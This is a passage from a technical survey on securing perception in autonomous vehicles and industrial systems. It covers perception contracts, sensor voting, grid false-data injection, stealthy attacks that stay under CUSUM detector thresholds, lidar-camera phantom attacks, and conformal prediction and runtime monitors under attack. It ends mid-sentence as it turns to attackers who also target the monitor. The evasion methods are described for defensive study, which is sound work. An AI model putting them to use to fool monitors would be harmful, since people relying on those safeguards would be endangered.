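These proofs assume correct equations of motion, a starting state inside the chosen set and commands that arrive on time. The timing assumption can change the result. Three tools proved that a controller swings a pendulum into the required range when it updates its command every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, assumed continuous updates and found that the same controller fails. Rahul Bulusu's *SoK* on resilience warns that a software task that overruns can, with no visible sign, delay commands longer than a stability proof allows.

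### No formula for a pedestrian

The car-following network receives the distance to the car ahead as a number. A camera-based system has to infer that distance from an image, which makes it hard to state a requirement that a verifier can check. An engineer can write "if a pedestrian is within 40 m, report one", but the verifier needs "a pedestrian is within 40 m" expressed as a condition on pixel values. Nobody has a formula for the set of images that contain a pedestrian. Such a formula would be a perfect pedestrian detector, and the car could use it instead of the network. Listing the images is also impossible, since the number of possible 224 × 224 colour images has more than 360,000 digits.

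The image tasks in VNN-COMP avoid the difficulty by starting from a photograph with a known label and checking whether small changes to it alter the network's answer. A proof therefore covers only images close to that photograph. One task uses camera movements instead of arbitrary pixel changes, which is more realistic, but the movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre. The car in the braking example travels about 70,000 times that distance between two images.

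### Assuming a bound on perception error

A perception contract is a stated limit on how wrong perception may be. The engineer proves that the rest of the machine is safe whenever perception stays within that limit, so the proof does not have to include the images.

In the braking example, let the contract require the network to report every pedestrian within 40 m, with a distance error of at most e. The planner brakes when the reported distance falls to T or less. In the worst case the report is e too long, and the car travels another 0.7 m before the next image. It needs 20.7 m to stop, so it stops in time if

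T − e − 0.7 ≥ 20.7, or T ≥ 21.4 + e.

With e = 3 m, braking at a reported 24.4 m is enough. This proof is short, needs no knowledge of the network's internals and still holds after a software update if the new network satisfies the same contract. It also gives the perception team a measurable target.

Engineers still have to show that the network meets the contract, and they usually do this by testing. If 3,000 independent test images contain no violation, the violation rate is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. At 20 images a second, a rate of 0.1% would allow one violation every 50 seconds on average. The estimate also applies only to conditions like those in the test. A contract that allowed for the 20 m error from the striped-pattern attack on a stereo camera would need T = 41.4 m, beyond the detector's 40 m range. A larger braking distance therefore cannot make the planner safe against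 that attack, so the contract has to exclude it and something else has to prevent or detect it.

### Generated images and the taxiing aircraft

Another reply is to let a second neural network define the images. A generative model learns from example photographs to produce an image from a few numbers. In the aircraft taxiing studies, a camera-based network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, the study that introduced the approach for this aircraft, joined an image generator to the controller:

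command = controller(generator(p, θ, z₁, z₂)).

Here p is the aircraft's distance from the centre line and θ is its heading error. The other two numbers, z₁ and z₂, range from −0.8 to 0.8 and stand for changes in the surroundings. The combined network has four inputs instead of thousands of pixels. Its requirement can refer to p and θ, so the verifier can treat it much like an ACAS Xu network.

Ali ArjomandBigdeli, Andrew Mata and Stanley Bak later divided the possible states into regions and approximated the combined network in each one by a linear formula with an error margin. The margin plays the same role as δ in the lane example, so a reachability tool can use the formulas in place of the network. VNN-COMP included 60 checks of whether the network stays within these margins. Six of the seven tools settled all 60, with 59 proofs and one counterexample.

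A related task is closer to the braking example. A generator produces a camera image of a vehicle at a requested distance, and a second network estimates the distance from the image. The estimate must stay close to the requested distance. Three tools settled all 21 problems, proving 9 and finding counterexamples to 12. The verifier cannot determine whether a counterexample means that the second network misjudged the image or that the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance.

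The proofs have the same uncertainty, because they apply to a real taxiway only if the generator can produce every image the camera might record, each for the correct p and θ. In the taxiing studies, two numbers, z₁ and z₂, have to represent all variation in light, weather and surface markings. Engineers can test this by taking real photographs and searching for the values of z₁ and z₂ that best reproduce each one, but as with a contract, this gives only statistical evidence about ordinary conditions. A generator trained on photographs of normal taxiways is unlikely to produce an image of a taxiway with an adversarial patch painted on it. The verifier could also allow every pixel of the generated image to change by a small amount, but that would bring back the thousands of inputs that the generator was meant to remove, and a painted patch would still change pixels by more than that amount.

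## Can other sensors and the laws of physics expose a false reading?

A perception contract fails when an attacker pushes the error past the agreed limit, and the network that made the error usually gives no sign of it. Other measurements may reveal the error. A second sensor may measure the same distance in a different way, and the laws of motion rule out many sequences of readings. The attacker then has to falsify several measurements consistently.

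### Outvoting a false sensor

Suppose three sensors measure the distance to a pedestrian and report 30.1, 29.8 and 12.0 m. Their average is 24.0 m, and an attacker who controls the third sensor can shift that average by any amount. The median, or middle value, is 29.8 m. The median of three readings stays within the range of the other two when one sensor is false, whatever that sensor reports.

Taking the median withstands q compromised sensors if there are at least 2q + 1 sensors in total. The uncompromised sensors are then in the majority, so the median always lies within the range of their readings. With only 2q sensors, an attacker can make q of them agree on a false distance, and the readings alone can't show which half is compromised. For example, a disagreement between two sensors shows that something is wrong, but not which sensor is at fault.

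Few machines carry five copies of a sensor. They carry sensors that measure different quantities, which are linked because the machine moves in a predictable way. Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2012), in *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks*, extended the counting rule to such systems. They use the model

x(t + 1) = A·x(t), y(t) = C·x(t) + e(t).

The state x might contain a distance and a speed. The matrix A describes how the state changes from one step to the next, and C relates the state to the readings y. The attacker adds e to the readings, and e is always zero for an honest sensor but can take any value for a corrupted one. The system is observable if honest readings over time determine the state. Software can recover the state despite any q corrupted sensors exactly when the system stays observable after any 2q sensors are removed.

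To see why, suppose that removing some 2q sensors makes two states, a and b, indistinguishable. An attacker who corrupts q of those sensors can make one half of the 2q match a and the other half match b. No software can then tell whether the state is a and the second half is corrupted, or the state is b and the first half is. Conversely, if two states can each explain the same readings with q corrupted sensors, they disagree on at most 2q sensors, and removing those makes the states indistinguishable.

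Whether a car can withstand a corrupted sensor depends on what its sensors measure as well as how many it has. When a car closes on another at a constant speed, one distance sensor read twice gives both the gap and the speed, so three distance sensors withstand one corrupted sensor. If a speed sensor replaces one of the three, the car loses this protection, because a speed sensor alone gives no information about the gap. An attacker can then add a constant 5 m to one distance sensor's readings. Both reported distances still shrink at the measured speed, so the speed sensor can't show which one is false. If the error grew noticeably over time, it could.

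Fawzi and colleagues proved that for almost all choices of A and C, the state can be recovered when just under half the sensors are corrupted, the largest number possible. The car with one speed sensor is an exception, and such exceptions may be common because engineers often choose sensors that each measure one quantity. *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks* (2025) shows that if s sensors are corrupted, and the system always stays observable when s sensors are removed but not always when 2s are, the readings leave a finite list of possible states. For the car, the list has two entries, 5 m apart, and the planner can brake for the shorter gap.

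Finding the true state can take a lot of computation. The best possible method looks for the smallest set of corrupted sensors that explains the readings. With 20 sensors, there are about 430,000 sets of fewer than half the sensors, and with 40 there are about 480 billion. Fawzi and colleagues therefore minimise the total size of the discrepancies instead of the number of corrupted sensors. This problem can be solved efficiently, but the method may withstand fewer corrupted sensors.

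The theorem assumes exact readings, known linear equations and an attacker who controls the same sensors throughout. Real readings contain noise, and an attacker can hide small errors in that noise.

### Checking readings against a prediction

A monitor can also check a single sensor against a physical model. *A Survey of Physics-Based Attack Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Giraldo, Urbina and colleagues, 2018) describes monitors that model how an industrial plant's sensor readings change over time and look for readings that do not fit. The difference between a reading and the model's prediction is called the residual.

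A water tank might have a level sensor that reports once a minute. A monitor predicts each reading by adding the metered inflow to the last reported level and subtracting the metered outflow. The simplest test raises an alarm when one residual, the difference between the reported and predicted levels, exceeds a threshold, say 2 cm. An attacker who controls the level sensor can make it read 2 cm too low in the first minute, 4 cm too low in the second, and so on. The controller pumps in extra water to hold the reported level steady, so the real level rises by 2 cm a minute. If the tank has 1 m of spare height, it overflows after 50 minutes without an alarm.

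A better test accumulates the residuals. *A Physics-Based Attack Detection Technique in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) uses the popular cumulative sum, or CUSUM:

Sₖ₊₁ = max(0, Sₖ + rₖ − δ), starting from S₀ = 0,

where rₖ is the size of the residual at step k. The monitor raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold γ and then resets S to zero. Engineers choose δ large enough that S does not keep growing in normal operation. With δ = 0.5 cm and γ = 5 cm, the attacker can use up the 5 cm once and must then keep the average residual at 0.5 cm a minute. The tank now takes 190 minutes to overflow, which gives the operators more than two extra hours to notice the water.

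Accumulation slows this attack but does not stop it. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) calls this a "zero-alarm attack" and calculates how far it can push a system. It also shows how to set the threshold for a chosen false-alarm rate. A low threshold limits the attacker but may exhaust the operators with false alarms. If 0.1% of readings cause a false alarm, one sensor that reports every minute produces about ten a week, and a plant with 500 such sensors produces 720 a day.

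Detection rate is a poor measure of defenses against an attacker who designs the attack to stay below the detection threshold. In *Limiting The Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Cardenas and colleagues (2016) instead proposed measuring how much harm an attacker can do undetected for a given limit on false alarms. In simulations and on real industrial equipment, they found that suitably combining and configuring detectors could reduce that harm in several cases.

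### False data that fits the power grid

The attacker who targeted the tank had to stay within the monitor's tolerance. In a power grid, an attacker who controls the right meters can cause an error of any size without changing the residual.

Grid operators estimate the state of a grid from meters at substations and on power lines. In a common simplified model, the readings are z = Hx + noise. The state x contains the voltage angles at the points where lines meet, and the matrix H depends on the grid's layout and the electrical properties of its lines. Software finds the state x̂ that best fits the readings and raises an alarm if the length of the residual vector, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold.

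Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed how to defeat this test. The attacker chooses an error c and adds Hc to the readings. Because the best fit is a linear function of the readings, the estimate moves from x̂ to x̂ + c, and the new residual is

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂.

The residual after the attack equals the residual before it, so the test has the same result at any threshold. The false readings describe a different but physically possible state of the grid.

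For example, suppose three identical lines connect points A, B and C. In the simplified model, the flow from A to C equals the flow from A to B plus the flow from B to C. The true flows are 70 megawatts from A to C, 50 from A to B and 20 from B to C. If an attacker changes only the A–B reading to 60, the sum becomes 80 instead of 70, and the software can raise an alarm, though it cannot tell which meter is false. If the attacker also changes the B–C reading to 10, the sum is 70 again and the software accepts both false readings.

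The example has m = 3 meters and n = 2 unknown angles, since the third angle is the reference. Liu and colleagues proved that an attacker with access to more than m − n meters can always construct such an attack, so any two meters are enough here. Larger grids have more redundancy, but each voltage angle affects only nearby meters, so a few meters can still be enough. In a simulated grid with 300 connection points and 1,122 meters, an attacker who controlled 10 meters could usually inject a chosen error into one chosen variable. When the attacker could settle for any undetectable error, their search found an attack using four meters in about 110 milliseconds on an ordinary PC.

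Preparing the attack is much harder than computing it. The attacker needs the current layout of the grid, which changes with maintenance and breakdowns and is normally available only in guarded control centres. Many of the meters are also behind locked fences. Liu and colleagues point out that the simplified model becomes inaccurate for large grids, and that experienced operators may notice something odd. They produced a wrong estimate in simulation but did not show that it would cause a blackout.

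An operator can block this attack by securing enough meters that their readings alone determine the whole state. Any nonzero c would then require changing at least one secured reading, which the attacker cannot do. In the triangle, securing two meters is enough. Liu and colleagues cite later work by Bobba and others on the minimum number of meters an operator must protect.

### Camera, lidar and radar together

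A car compares the objects that its different sensors appear to show, because no equation as exact as H links a camera image to a laser echo. Most cars pair radar with a camera or lidar. Radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and it works well in rain and fog but gives only a coarse outline.

Late fusion runs a separate detector on each sensor's data and then matches the results. The software projects a box found by lidar into the camera image and accepts the match if it overlaps enough with the camera's box, usually measured as the area the boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Disagreements are easy to detect because the software has two lists of objects to compare. Early fusion combines the data, or simple features computed from it, before detection, so that one network can find an object that is faint in both sensors. However, it may be impossible to tell how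 much weight the network gave each sensor.

Disagreement between sensors can expose a false reading because the sensors depend on different physics. A phantom object created with laser pulses doesn't appear in the camera image, and a pedestrian printed on the back of a van appears flat in the lidar data, so an attacker needs a second method to fool both sensors.

The car still has to decide what to do when its sensors disagree. An attacker can stop it by fooling one sensor if it brakes whenever any sensor reports an obstacle, or hide a pedestrian by blinding one if it brakes only when all of them agree. Braking when two out of three agree prevents both attacks as long as the other two sensors work, but it gives much less protection if one of those is weak. Suppose that, independently of each other, the camera and lidar each detect a pedestrian 95% of the time and the radar 70%. At least two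 agree 97% of the time. An attacker who blinds the lidar lowers this to 67%, because the camera and radar must now both detect the pedestrian.

Fusion of continuous values, such as the car's own position, has a similar weakness. A common method weights each estimate by 1/σ², where σ is its expected error. If matching the lidar data to a map is accurate to 0.1 m and satellite navigation to 0.5 m, satellite navigation gets only 4% of the weight, and a false shift of 5 m in the satellite position moves the combined estimate by 19 cm. On a featureless road, where the map match may be accurate only to 1 m, the weight rises to 80% and the same false shift moves the combined estimate by 4 m, so an attacker can wait for such a road. *SoK*, a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, treats fusion as a stage that an error passes only if the attacked sensor dominates the result.

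### Attacks that keep the sensors in agreement

Research on attacks against sensor fusion is scarce. *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 peer-reviewed studies of attacks on vehicle perception published between 2019 and 2025. Only seven examined systems that fuse several sensors, and some of those attacked a single sensor. In one, false satellite signals disrupted a fused position estimate, and in another, an attack through the camera alone disrupted a detector that also used lidar. The review found only four studies of coordinated attacks on several sensors.

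One method, the frustum attack, exploits the fact that cameras measure distance poorly. A box in an image corresponds to a frustum, a pyramid of space with its tip at the camera. Anything of the right shape within that pyramid fits the box. An attacker who finds a real car in the camera's view can inject lidar points in front of or behind it on the same line of sight, and the camera image appears to confirm the false object.

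A phantom can pass the overlap test at a range of distances. In this example, a real car is 20 m away and a phantom of the same size is at distance Z. The area of the phantom's box in the image is proportional to 1/Z². If one box lies inside the other, as it roughly does for a camera at roof height, the overlap measure is (20/Z)² for a phantom behind the car and (Z/20)² for one in front. A threshold of 0.5 therefore accepts any phantom between 14.1 m and 28.3 m. A rule that lets each camera box confirm only one lidar object would leave either the phantom or the real car unconfirmed, but would not identify which one is real. Radar would help more, since it measures distance independently.

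Specially designed objects can fool several sensors without the attacker having to time or aim anything. The attacker searches for a shape and surface that lower the detection scores of all the sensors at once, averaged over many distances and angles. The shape affects where the lidar's laser pulses return from and how the object looks to a camera, and a reflective surface such as metal foil affects the radar. According to Khan and colleagues, Zhu and others showed in 2024 that such objects can interfere with camera, lidar and radar at once and get past redundancy checks. They would be a particular problem for majority voting, because the sensors would agree with one another.

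Khan and colleagues also proposed their own attack, which combines an infrared laser with lidar spoofing. The laser projects a pattern that the camera should record as a pedestrian, while a second device injects lidar points at the same place. The attacker needs a clear view of the car from 10 to 100 m away and rough knowledge of how its camera and lidar are aligned. The two signals must also occur within 10 to 50 milliseconds of each other. At 50 km/h, a car moves 0.7 m in 50 milliseconds, which is more than the width of a person.

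They simulated the result instead of building the equipment. They cut pedestrians out of images in KITTI, a public driving dataset, pasted them into other KITTI scenes, and added artificial lidar points at the matching positions. In the example they show, the detector reported the phantom pedestrian with a confidence of 0.74, compared with 0.43 for a real car farther away. They give no success rate over many scenes.

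The experiment does not answer the most important question, which is whether fooling the camera made any difference. Khan and colleagues call the detector, PointPillars, a fusion model, but elsewhere in the paper they list it among lidar-only detectors. If they ran it on lidar alone, the pasted picture had no effect on the score. A fair test would also alter each sensor alone and check whether a fusion detector rejects the single-sensor phantoms but accepts the combined one.

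The physical side of the attack is also untested. Car cameras have filters that block most infrared light above about 700 nanometres, so the attacker would need far more laser power, and too much power saturates the image. Air and sunlight weaken the pattern with distance, and real lidar spoofing needs precise timing. The review acknowledges these limits and claims only that fusion would fail if an attacker could produce such signals. The logic is sound, because comparing sensors cannot expose a phantom object that they all report, but even this claim needs a better experiment.

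### Consistency over time and between vehicles

A phantom that is consistent with every sensor's readings at one moment may still behave impossibly over time. On an open road, a pedestrian who first appears 10 m ahead should have been visible from farther away. An object that jumps 0.5 m sideways between images taken a twentieth of a second apart would be moving at 36 km/h. Software can test for such events as the tank monitor tests the water level, but the attacker can again evade the test by moving the phantom slowly and smoothly. A printed object that fools the detector throughout the approach passes these tests because it is physically present and stationary.

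The hardened lidar detector from 2020 makes a similar check within a single scan by looking for the shadow a real car leaves in the points behind it. An attacker with today's equipment may be able to fake the shadow too, by removing the points behind the phantom car.

Cars could also use radio to share and compare what they detect. A laser aimed at one car does not affect another car's lidar, so an object that only one of them reports is suspicious. But the second car's view may be blocked, and a printed sign or specially shaped object can fool both. An attacker can also falsify the messages. The 2q + 1 rule applies to cars as it does to sensors, but it gives no protection if one attacker can pose as many cars.

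False alarms matter more for all these checks than for most tests because attacks are rare. Suppose one trip in a million is attacked, and a check catches every attack but also raises a false alarm on one trip in a thousand. It would then produce about 1,000 false alarms for each attack, and a car that brakes hard at every alarm could cause more harm than the attacker. There are few tests of how well these checks work. Khan and colleagues found that 16 of the 48 studies recommended fusion or a defence aimed at it, often without evidence that it would stop the attack the study had demonstrated.

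### Learned detectors in water plants

Attackers have caused physical damage through industrial controllers. Fawzi and colleagues recount that in January 2000 an attacker took over the valve controllers of a sewage system in Queensland, Australia, and flooded a park, a river and a hotel's grounds with a million litres of sewage.

Writing equations for every tank, pump and valve in a plant is laborious, so many researchers instead train a neural network on records of normal operation. One common design compresses the readings into a few numbers and then reconstructs them. It reconstructs familiar combinations well and unusual ones badly, so the monitor uses the reconstruction error as its residual. *Cybersecurity Opportunities and Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Control Systems* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reviews 101 studies of such methods and of attacks on them. The detectors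 examine sensor and actuator data, commands sent over industrial networks, or the plant's logs and general network traffic.

A learned detector can find relations that no engineer wrote down, such as a pressure that always falls shortly after a certain pump stops. It can also raise false alarms when the plant enters a state missing from the records, for example during maintenance. It is also vulnerable to what Kim and colleagues call evasion, in which an attacker disguises harmful inputs as ordinary operating data. The attacker searches for false readings that keep the reconstruction error below the threshold while the real process moves towards a dangerous state, a method similar to an attack on an image classifier.

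Physics makes this search harder than it is for images. An attacker who secretly drains a tank has to falsify the readings for its level, the flow in the outlet pipe and perhaps the pressure downstream. Each sensor outside the attacker's control limits the choice of false readings, as each secured meter does in a power grid. A test that lets the attacker change every reading freely therefore exaggerates the danger, although using only crude, fixed attacks understates it.

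An attacker who controls all the relevant readings may not need to search. They can record an ordinary day and play it back while they operate the valves, so the detector receives normal data. Operators can respond by making small random changes to a pump's speed and checking that the flow readings follow them, which recorded readings will not do. But an attacker who can read the pump commands and has a good model of the plant can calculate the expected response and add it to the recording.

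## Can a monitor tell when perception should not be trusted?

Cross-checks compare perception with a second sensor or a physical law, but many perception errors conflict with neither. A runtime monitor can instead look for signs of error in the image or in the network that processes it. Most such monitors learn from data, so they can fail in much the same ways as the network they monitor. They also need to be far more reliable than most published tests require, because a camera that takes 20 images a second produces 72,000 an hour.

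### What a monitor measures

Many monitors measure how far an image lies from the training data. Pixels are a poor basis for this, since two photographs of the same street can differ in every pixel. The monitor therefore uses the list of numbers h that a late layer of the network computes from the image. It compares h with the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of the same numbers over the training images:

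D = √( (h − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ) ).

D is the Mahalanobis distance. If h is a single number, D is how many standard deviations h lies from the mean. Other monitors measure the distance to the nearest training images, or raise an alarm when h falls outside boxes drawn around examples the network got right.

Another approach is to train several networks separately, run them on the same image and measure how much their answers differ. If five networks place a pedestrian at 30, 31, 29, 30 and 30 m, the standard deviation is 0.6 m. If the estimates are 12, 30, 45, 22 and 31 m, it is 10.9 m, and the planner should not rely on the average of 28 m. Running five networks takes five times the computing power, and they may make the same mistakes if they were trained on the same data. An attack that carries over between them can make all five give the same wrong answer.

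A failure predictor directly estimates the chance of a perception error. Developers run the perception network on labelled images, record where it fails, and train a second model to predict those failures. They train an attack detector similarly, using clean and attacked images, to output the probability that an image has been attacked.

Out-of-distribution monitors, which flag unusual images, can be little better than guessing at identifying the images a network gets wrong. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, ran an object detector on everyday photographs and labelled a photograph unsafe if the detector missed anyone in it. They then measured how often a monitor ranked a random unsafe photograph as more suspicious than a random safe one, which guessing would do 50% of the time. Three standard out-of-distribution monitors scored between 52.5% and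 54.3%. The photographs came from the same collection as the detector's training data, so there was little unusual for these monitors to find.

Zimmermann and colleagues' own failure predictor scored 92.9%. It compares the detector's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model, and treats a mismatch as a warning. The comparison with the other three monitors favours it, because they were not trained on labelled failures, but a model that used the labels with DINO's features alone scored only 69.1%. When the threshold was set to reject 5% of the safe photographs, the detector found 84.5% of the people in the accepted photographs, compared with 64.3% across all the photographs. In bad weather, the rate rose only from 66.1% to 71.4%. Some of the improvement may come from rejecting crowded scenes, where a detector is likely to miss someone, and a car in a busy street cannot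 reject them all.

### Conformal prediction

The monitors above produce a score, and someone has to decide how high is too high. Conformal prediction sets the threshold so that it comes with a guarantee. Instead of one answer, it returns a set of answers that contains the truth with probability at least 1 − α, where the developer chooses α. Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*, describe the common "split" version, which works with any trained model:

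1. Choose a score u(x, y) that measures how badly the answer y fits the image x. One choice is 1 minus the probability that the network gives to y.
2. Collect n labelled images that played no part in training, and compute the score of the correct answer for each.
3. Sort these scores and let q be the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new image, return every answer y with u(x, y) ≤ q.

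With n = 999 and α = 0.1, q is the 900th smallest score. Suppose q = 0.85 and the network gives a new image 60% for "pedestrian", 25% for "cyclist", 11% for "signpost" and 4% for "other". The scores are 0.40, 0.75, 0.89 and 0.96, so the set is {pedestrian, cyclist}. A monitor can raise an alarm when the set contains answers that require different actions. When the network estimates a distance, u can be the size of the error, and the set becomes an interval. If q is 2.4 m and the estimate is 30 m, the interval runs from 27.6 to 32.4 m. A planner could use such an interval instead of a perception contract's fixed error limit e.

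The proof assumes that the calibration images and the new image are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. The score of the new image's correct answer is then equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It falls in the first 900 with probability 90%, and in those cases the correct answer is in the set. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) points out that this argument does not depend on the model's accuracy. A poor model has the same guarantee, though it produces larger sets.

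The guarantee holds on average over all images. If nine in ten images come from daytime, the sets could contain the truth 94% of the time by day and only 54% at night, and the average would still be 90%. Also, α cannot be less than 1/(n + 1), so a failure rate of one in 72 million, which is one image per 1,000 hours of driving, would require about 72 million labelled calibration images.

### What an attack does to the guarantee

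An attacker alters the images that the car sees but not the calibration images, so the two groups of images are no longer exchangeable. In the example, an attack that cuts the probability of "pedestrian" from 60% to 10% raises its score to 0.90, which is above q, so "pedestrian" drops out of the prediction set. If the attack also raises the probability of "signpost" to 85%, the set is {signpost}. A monitor that looks for ambiguous sets raises no alarm, because this set contains only one answer. An attacker who can do this to every image reduces coverage from 90% to zero.

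Robust versions restore the guarantee against attacks that alter the image by no more than a distance ε. For each answer, they compute a lower bound on the score over every image within ε of the one received. The unaltered image is one of these, so the bound for the correct answer is no higher than its score before the attack. If the correct answer would have been in the set without the attack, it is therefore in the robust set too. If the score can change by at most 0.1 within that distance, the method accepts every answer scoring up to 0.95 instead of 0.85. This adds "signpost" to the set in the unattacked example, and the larger set is less useful to a planner.

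Computing the bound was the expensive part in earlier work, which used either network verifiers or many noisy copies of each image. Massena and colleagues use networks whose design limits how fast the output can change with the input, and report almost no extra running time, even on ImageNet. Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2025), in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust*, add random noise to each image once, during calibration and in operation. If the noise has standard deviation s and the attack changes the image by at most r, the set contains the truth with probability at least

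Φ( Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − r/s ).

This applies the randomised-smoothing formula to the whole procedure instead of a single label. With 1 − α = 90%, an attack half as large as the noise lowers the guarantee to 78%, and one as large as the noise lowers it to 61%. To keep 90% in the first case, the developer calibrates for 96.3%, which makes the sets larger. The guarantee is an average over the random noise, so an attacker who can predict the noise can break it. The guarantee is also practically useless against a sticker, like the earlier smoothing certificate.

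Developers can also attack the calibration images. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness with Conformal Prediction* (2025) explains that exchangeability requires only that calibration and new images have gone through the same process, so the images need not be clean. Attacked calibration images have higher scores, which raises q and enlarges the sets. Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, found that a suitable attack during calibration keeps the success rate near its target over a range of attack strengths. But the developer has to guess roughly what the attacker will do.

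*Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) tested this kind of repair on questions with four possible answers, rather than on camera images, using a rule that let the system act alone or pass the case to someone else. Calibrating on attacked cases brought the success rate back to 90.0%, but the average set grew from 2.4 answers to 3.1. The system then acted alone in 3.6% of cases, compared with 44.6% when there was no attack and the calibration was clean. A car that handed over the other 96% of its decisions would hardly be automated. The repair also requires knowing in advance which cases the attacker will target, and a defender who knew that could simply discard them.

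### Counting false alarms

A false-alarm rate of 1% sounds low. At 72,000 images an hour, it produces 720 false alarms an hour, or one every five seconds. If an engineer wants no more than one false alarm per 1,000 hours and the monitor judges each image separately, the rate can be at most

1 / (1,000 × 72,000) = 1.4 × 10⁻⁸,

or about 1.4 in 100 million. Showing this with 95% confidence would take around 216 million independent images without a false alarm, which is 3,000 hours of driving.

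Combining images makes the monitor much more reliable if their errors are independent. Suppose the monitor flags 1% of good images and 80% of bad ones, and the car reacts only when at least six of the last ten images are flagged. The chance of six or more false flags among ten images is about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which gives less than one false alarm in 60,000 hours. When perception has failed, ten bad images produce at least six flags 97% of the time. The rule therefore raises fewer false alarms and misses fewer failures than the single-image monitor, but it takes longer to react. Ten images span 0.45 s, in which a car at 50 km/h covers 6.3 m. The car in the braking example has 27 images before it must brake, but only 12 on a wet road.

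Real errors, however, come in runs. Suppose the same 1% of false flags come from low sun and odd shadows that each last five seconds. The 720 flagged images then form about seven episodes an hour, all of which pass the six-out-of-ten test, so the car reacts to a false alarm about every eight minutes.

The gain from averaging has a simple limit. If any two images have errors with correlation ρ, then averaging n of them reduces random variation only as much as

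n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent images would. With ρ = 0.5, ten images are worth 1.8 independent ones, and a thousand are worth just under two. Missed errors have the same problem. If a monitor overlooks a printed patch in one image, it will probably overlook it in the next nine, so the 97% applies to intermittent errors and not to a persistent attack.

### Tests on aircraft, drones and cars

In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested three monitors on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. One checked whether the aircraft's position and attitude were within the operational design domain. Another compared four properties of the image, such as brightness and the amount of edges, with those of the training images. The third drew boxes around the network's internal features for correct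 detections and raised an alarm when new features fell outside them.

They scored all three against the network's actual errors. The network missed the runway, misplaced it or reported a false one in 20.2% of 2,212 synthetic images. The percentages in the table are derived from their results.

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct images rejected | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
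| Operating conditions | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
| Image properties | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| Internal features | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

On these images, the image-property monitor was barely better than rejecting images at random. The three monitors together caught about half the errors, but they rejected so many good images that the error rate among the accepted ones fell by only 2.5 percentage points. Some of those rejections were intended, since the operating-conditions monitor should reject an aircraft outside the domain even if the network still finds the runway. Dario and colleagues conclude that, with these monitors, the system is available too rarely for safety-critical use. The researchers judged each image separately and do not report detection delay.

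The monitors behaved very differently on artificially degraded images. With slight random noise, the network's error rate rose to 31.9%. The image-property monitor caught every error, but only because it rejected 99.8% of the images, including almost all the ones the network handled correctly. A test that counted only whether the monitor detected the noise would have rated it nearly perfect. With medium "frosted" blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the image-property monitor caught only about a sixth of the errors. Adding the internal-feature monitor raised this to 29%.

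Monitors for drones do better, but their task is easier. *Runtime Anomaly Detection for Drones* (2025) combines 44 rules about normal flight with a vote among five learned models. In a simulator, the combined monitor detected 93.84% of anomalies across six types of fault, such as engine failure and heavy wind, with 2.33% false positives. In *HEP Statistical Inference for UAV Fault Detection* (2026), on damaged rotor blades, the false-alarm rate was 20.4% when the monitor caught 80% of faults and 69.4% when it caught 95%. Both papers tested the detection of faults in the machine, so neither shows whether a monitor would detect that a drone's vision network had missed a power line.

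Sahu and colleagues built AD² to detect the three camera attacks they had used against the driving models Transfuser and Interfuser. It takes the current and previous images from three cameras with overlapping views. One part of the network detects inconsistencies between the cameras, another detects abrupt changes between the two moments, and the output is one of four labels: clean, blur, ghost objects or electromagnetic interference. Trained on one simulated route and tested on another, it labelled all 4,450 test samples correctly. Computing a label took 0.16 milliseconds on a workstation graphics card, but they did not measure how soon an alarm would follow the start of an attack during a drive.

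A perfect score on this test could still mean many false alarms on the road, because only 1,780 of the samples were clean. If those samples were independent, zero errors would put the false-alarm rate below 0.17% with 95% confidence, which still allows up to 121 false alarms an hour. CyberDet, an earlier detector in the same comparison, labelled 97.5% of the clean samples correctly, which would mean 1,800 false alarms an hour.

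AD² was also tested only on the three attacks it was trained on. Two general anomaly detectors in the comparison, which had not been trained on these attacks, recognised the blur but could not separate the ghost objects from clean images, and they labelled nearly all the clean images as interference. AD² might therefore miss a new attack or classify it as something harmless. The score also measures how well AD² detects attacks, whether or not they would cause harm. Transfuser drove its route perfectly under one pattern of interference, so an alarm would have interrupted a safe drive.

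Fewer tests measure harm directly. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) ran 54 scenarios in the CARLA simulator and counted a run as unsafe if the car hit the vehicle ahead or left its lane.

All 54 runs were safe with perfect perception, but 45 were unsafe with the learned perception network. The paper's method works out which true situations could have produced the network's output and corrects the output accordingly. This made 33 of the 45 unsafe runs safe. In the other 12, the true situation lay outside the set the method had learned from data, so its safety proof did not apply. The runs involved no attacker, but an attacker would try to cause this kind of failure.

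The field is still at an early stage. *Report on adversarial, context-aware and anomaly detection techniques* (Pikoulis, Mavrokefalidis and Lalos, 2026) describes the monitors of the European Union research project GuardAI as early baselines that still need validation in more realistic conditions.

### When the attacker also targets the monitor

An attacker who knows about the monitor can include it in the search for an adversarial example. If M is the monitor's alarm score, the attacker solves

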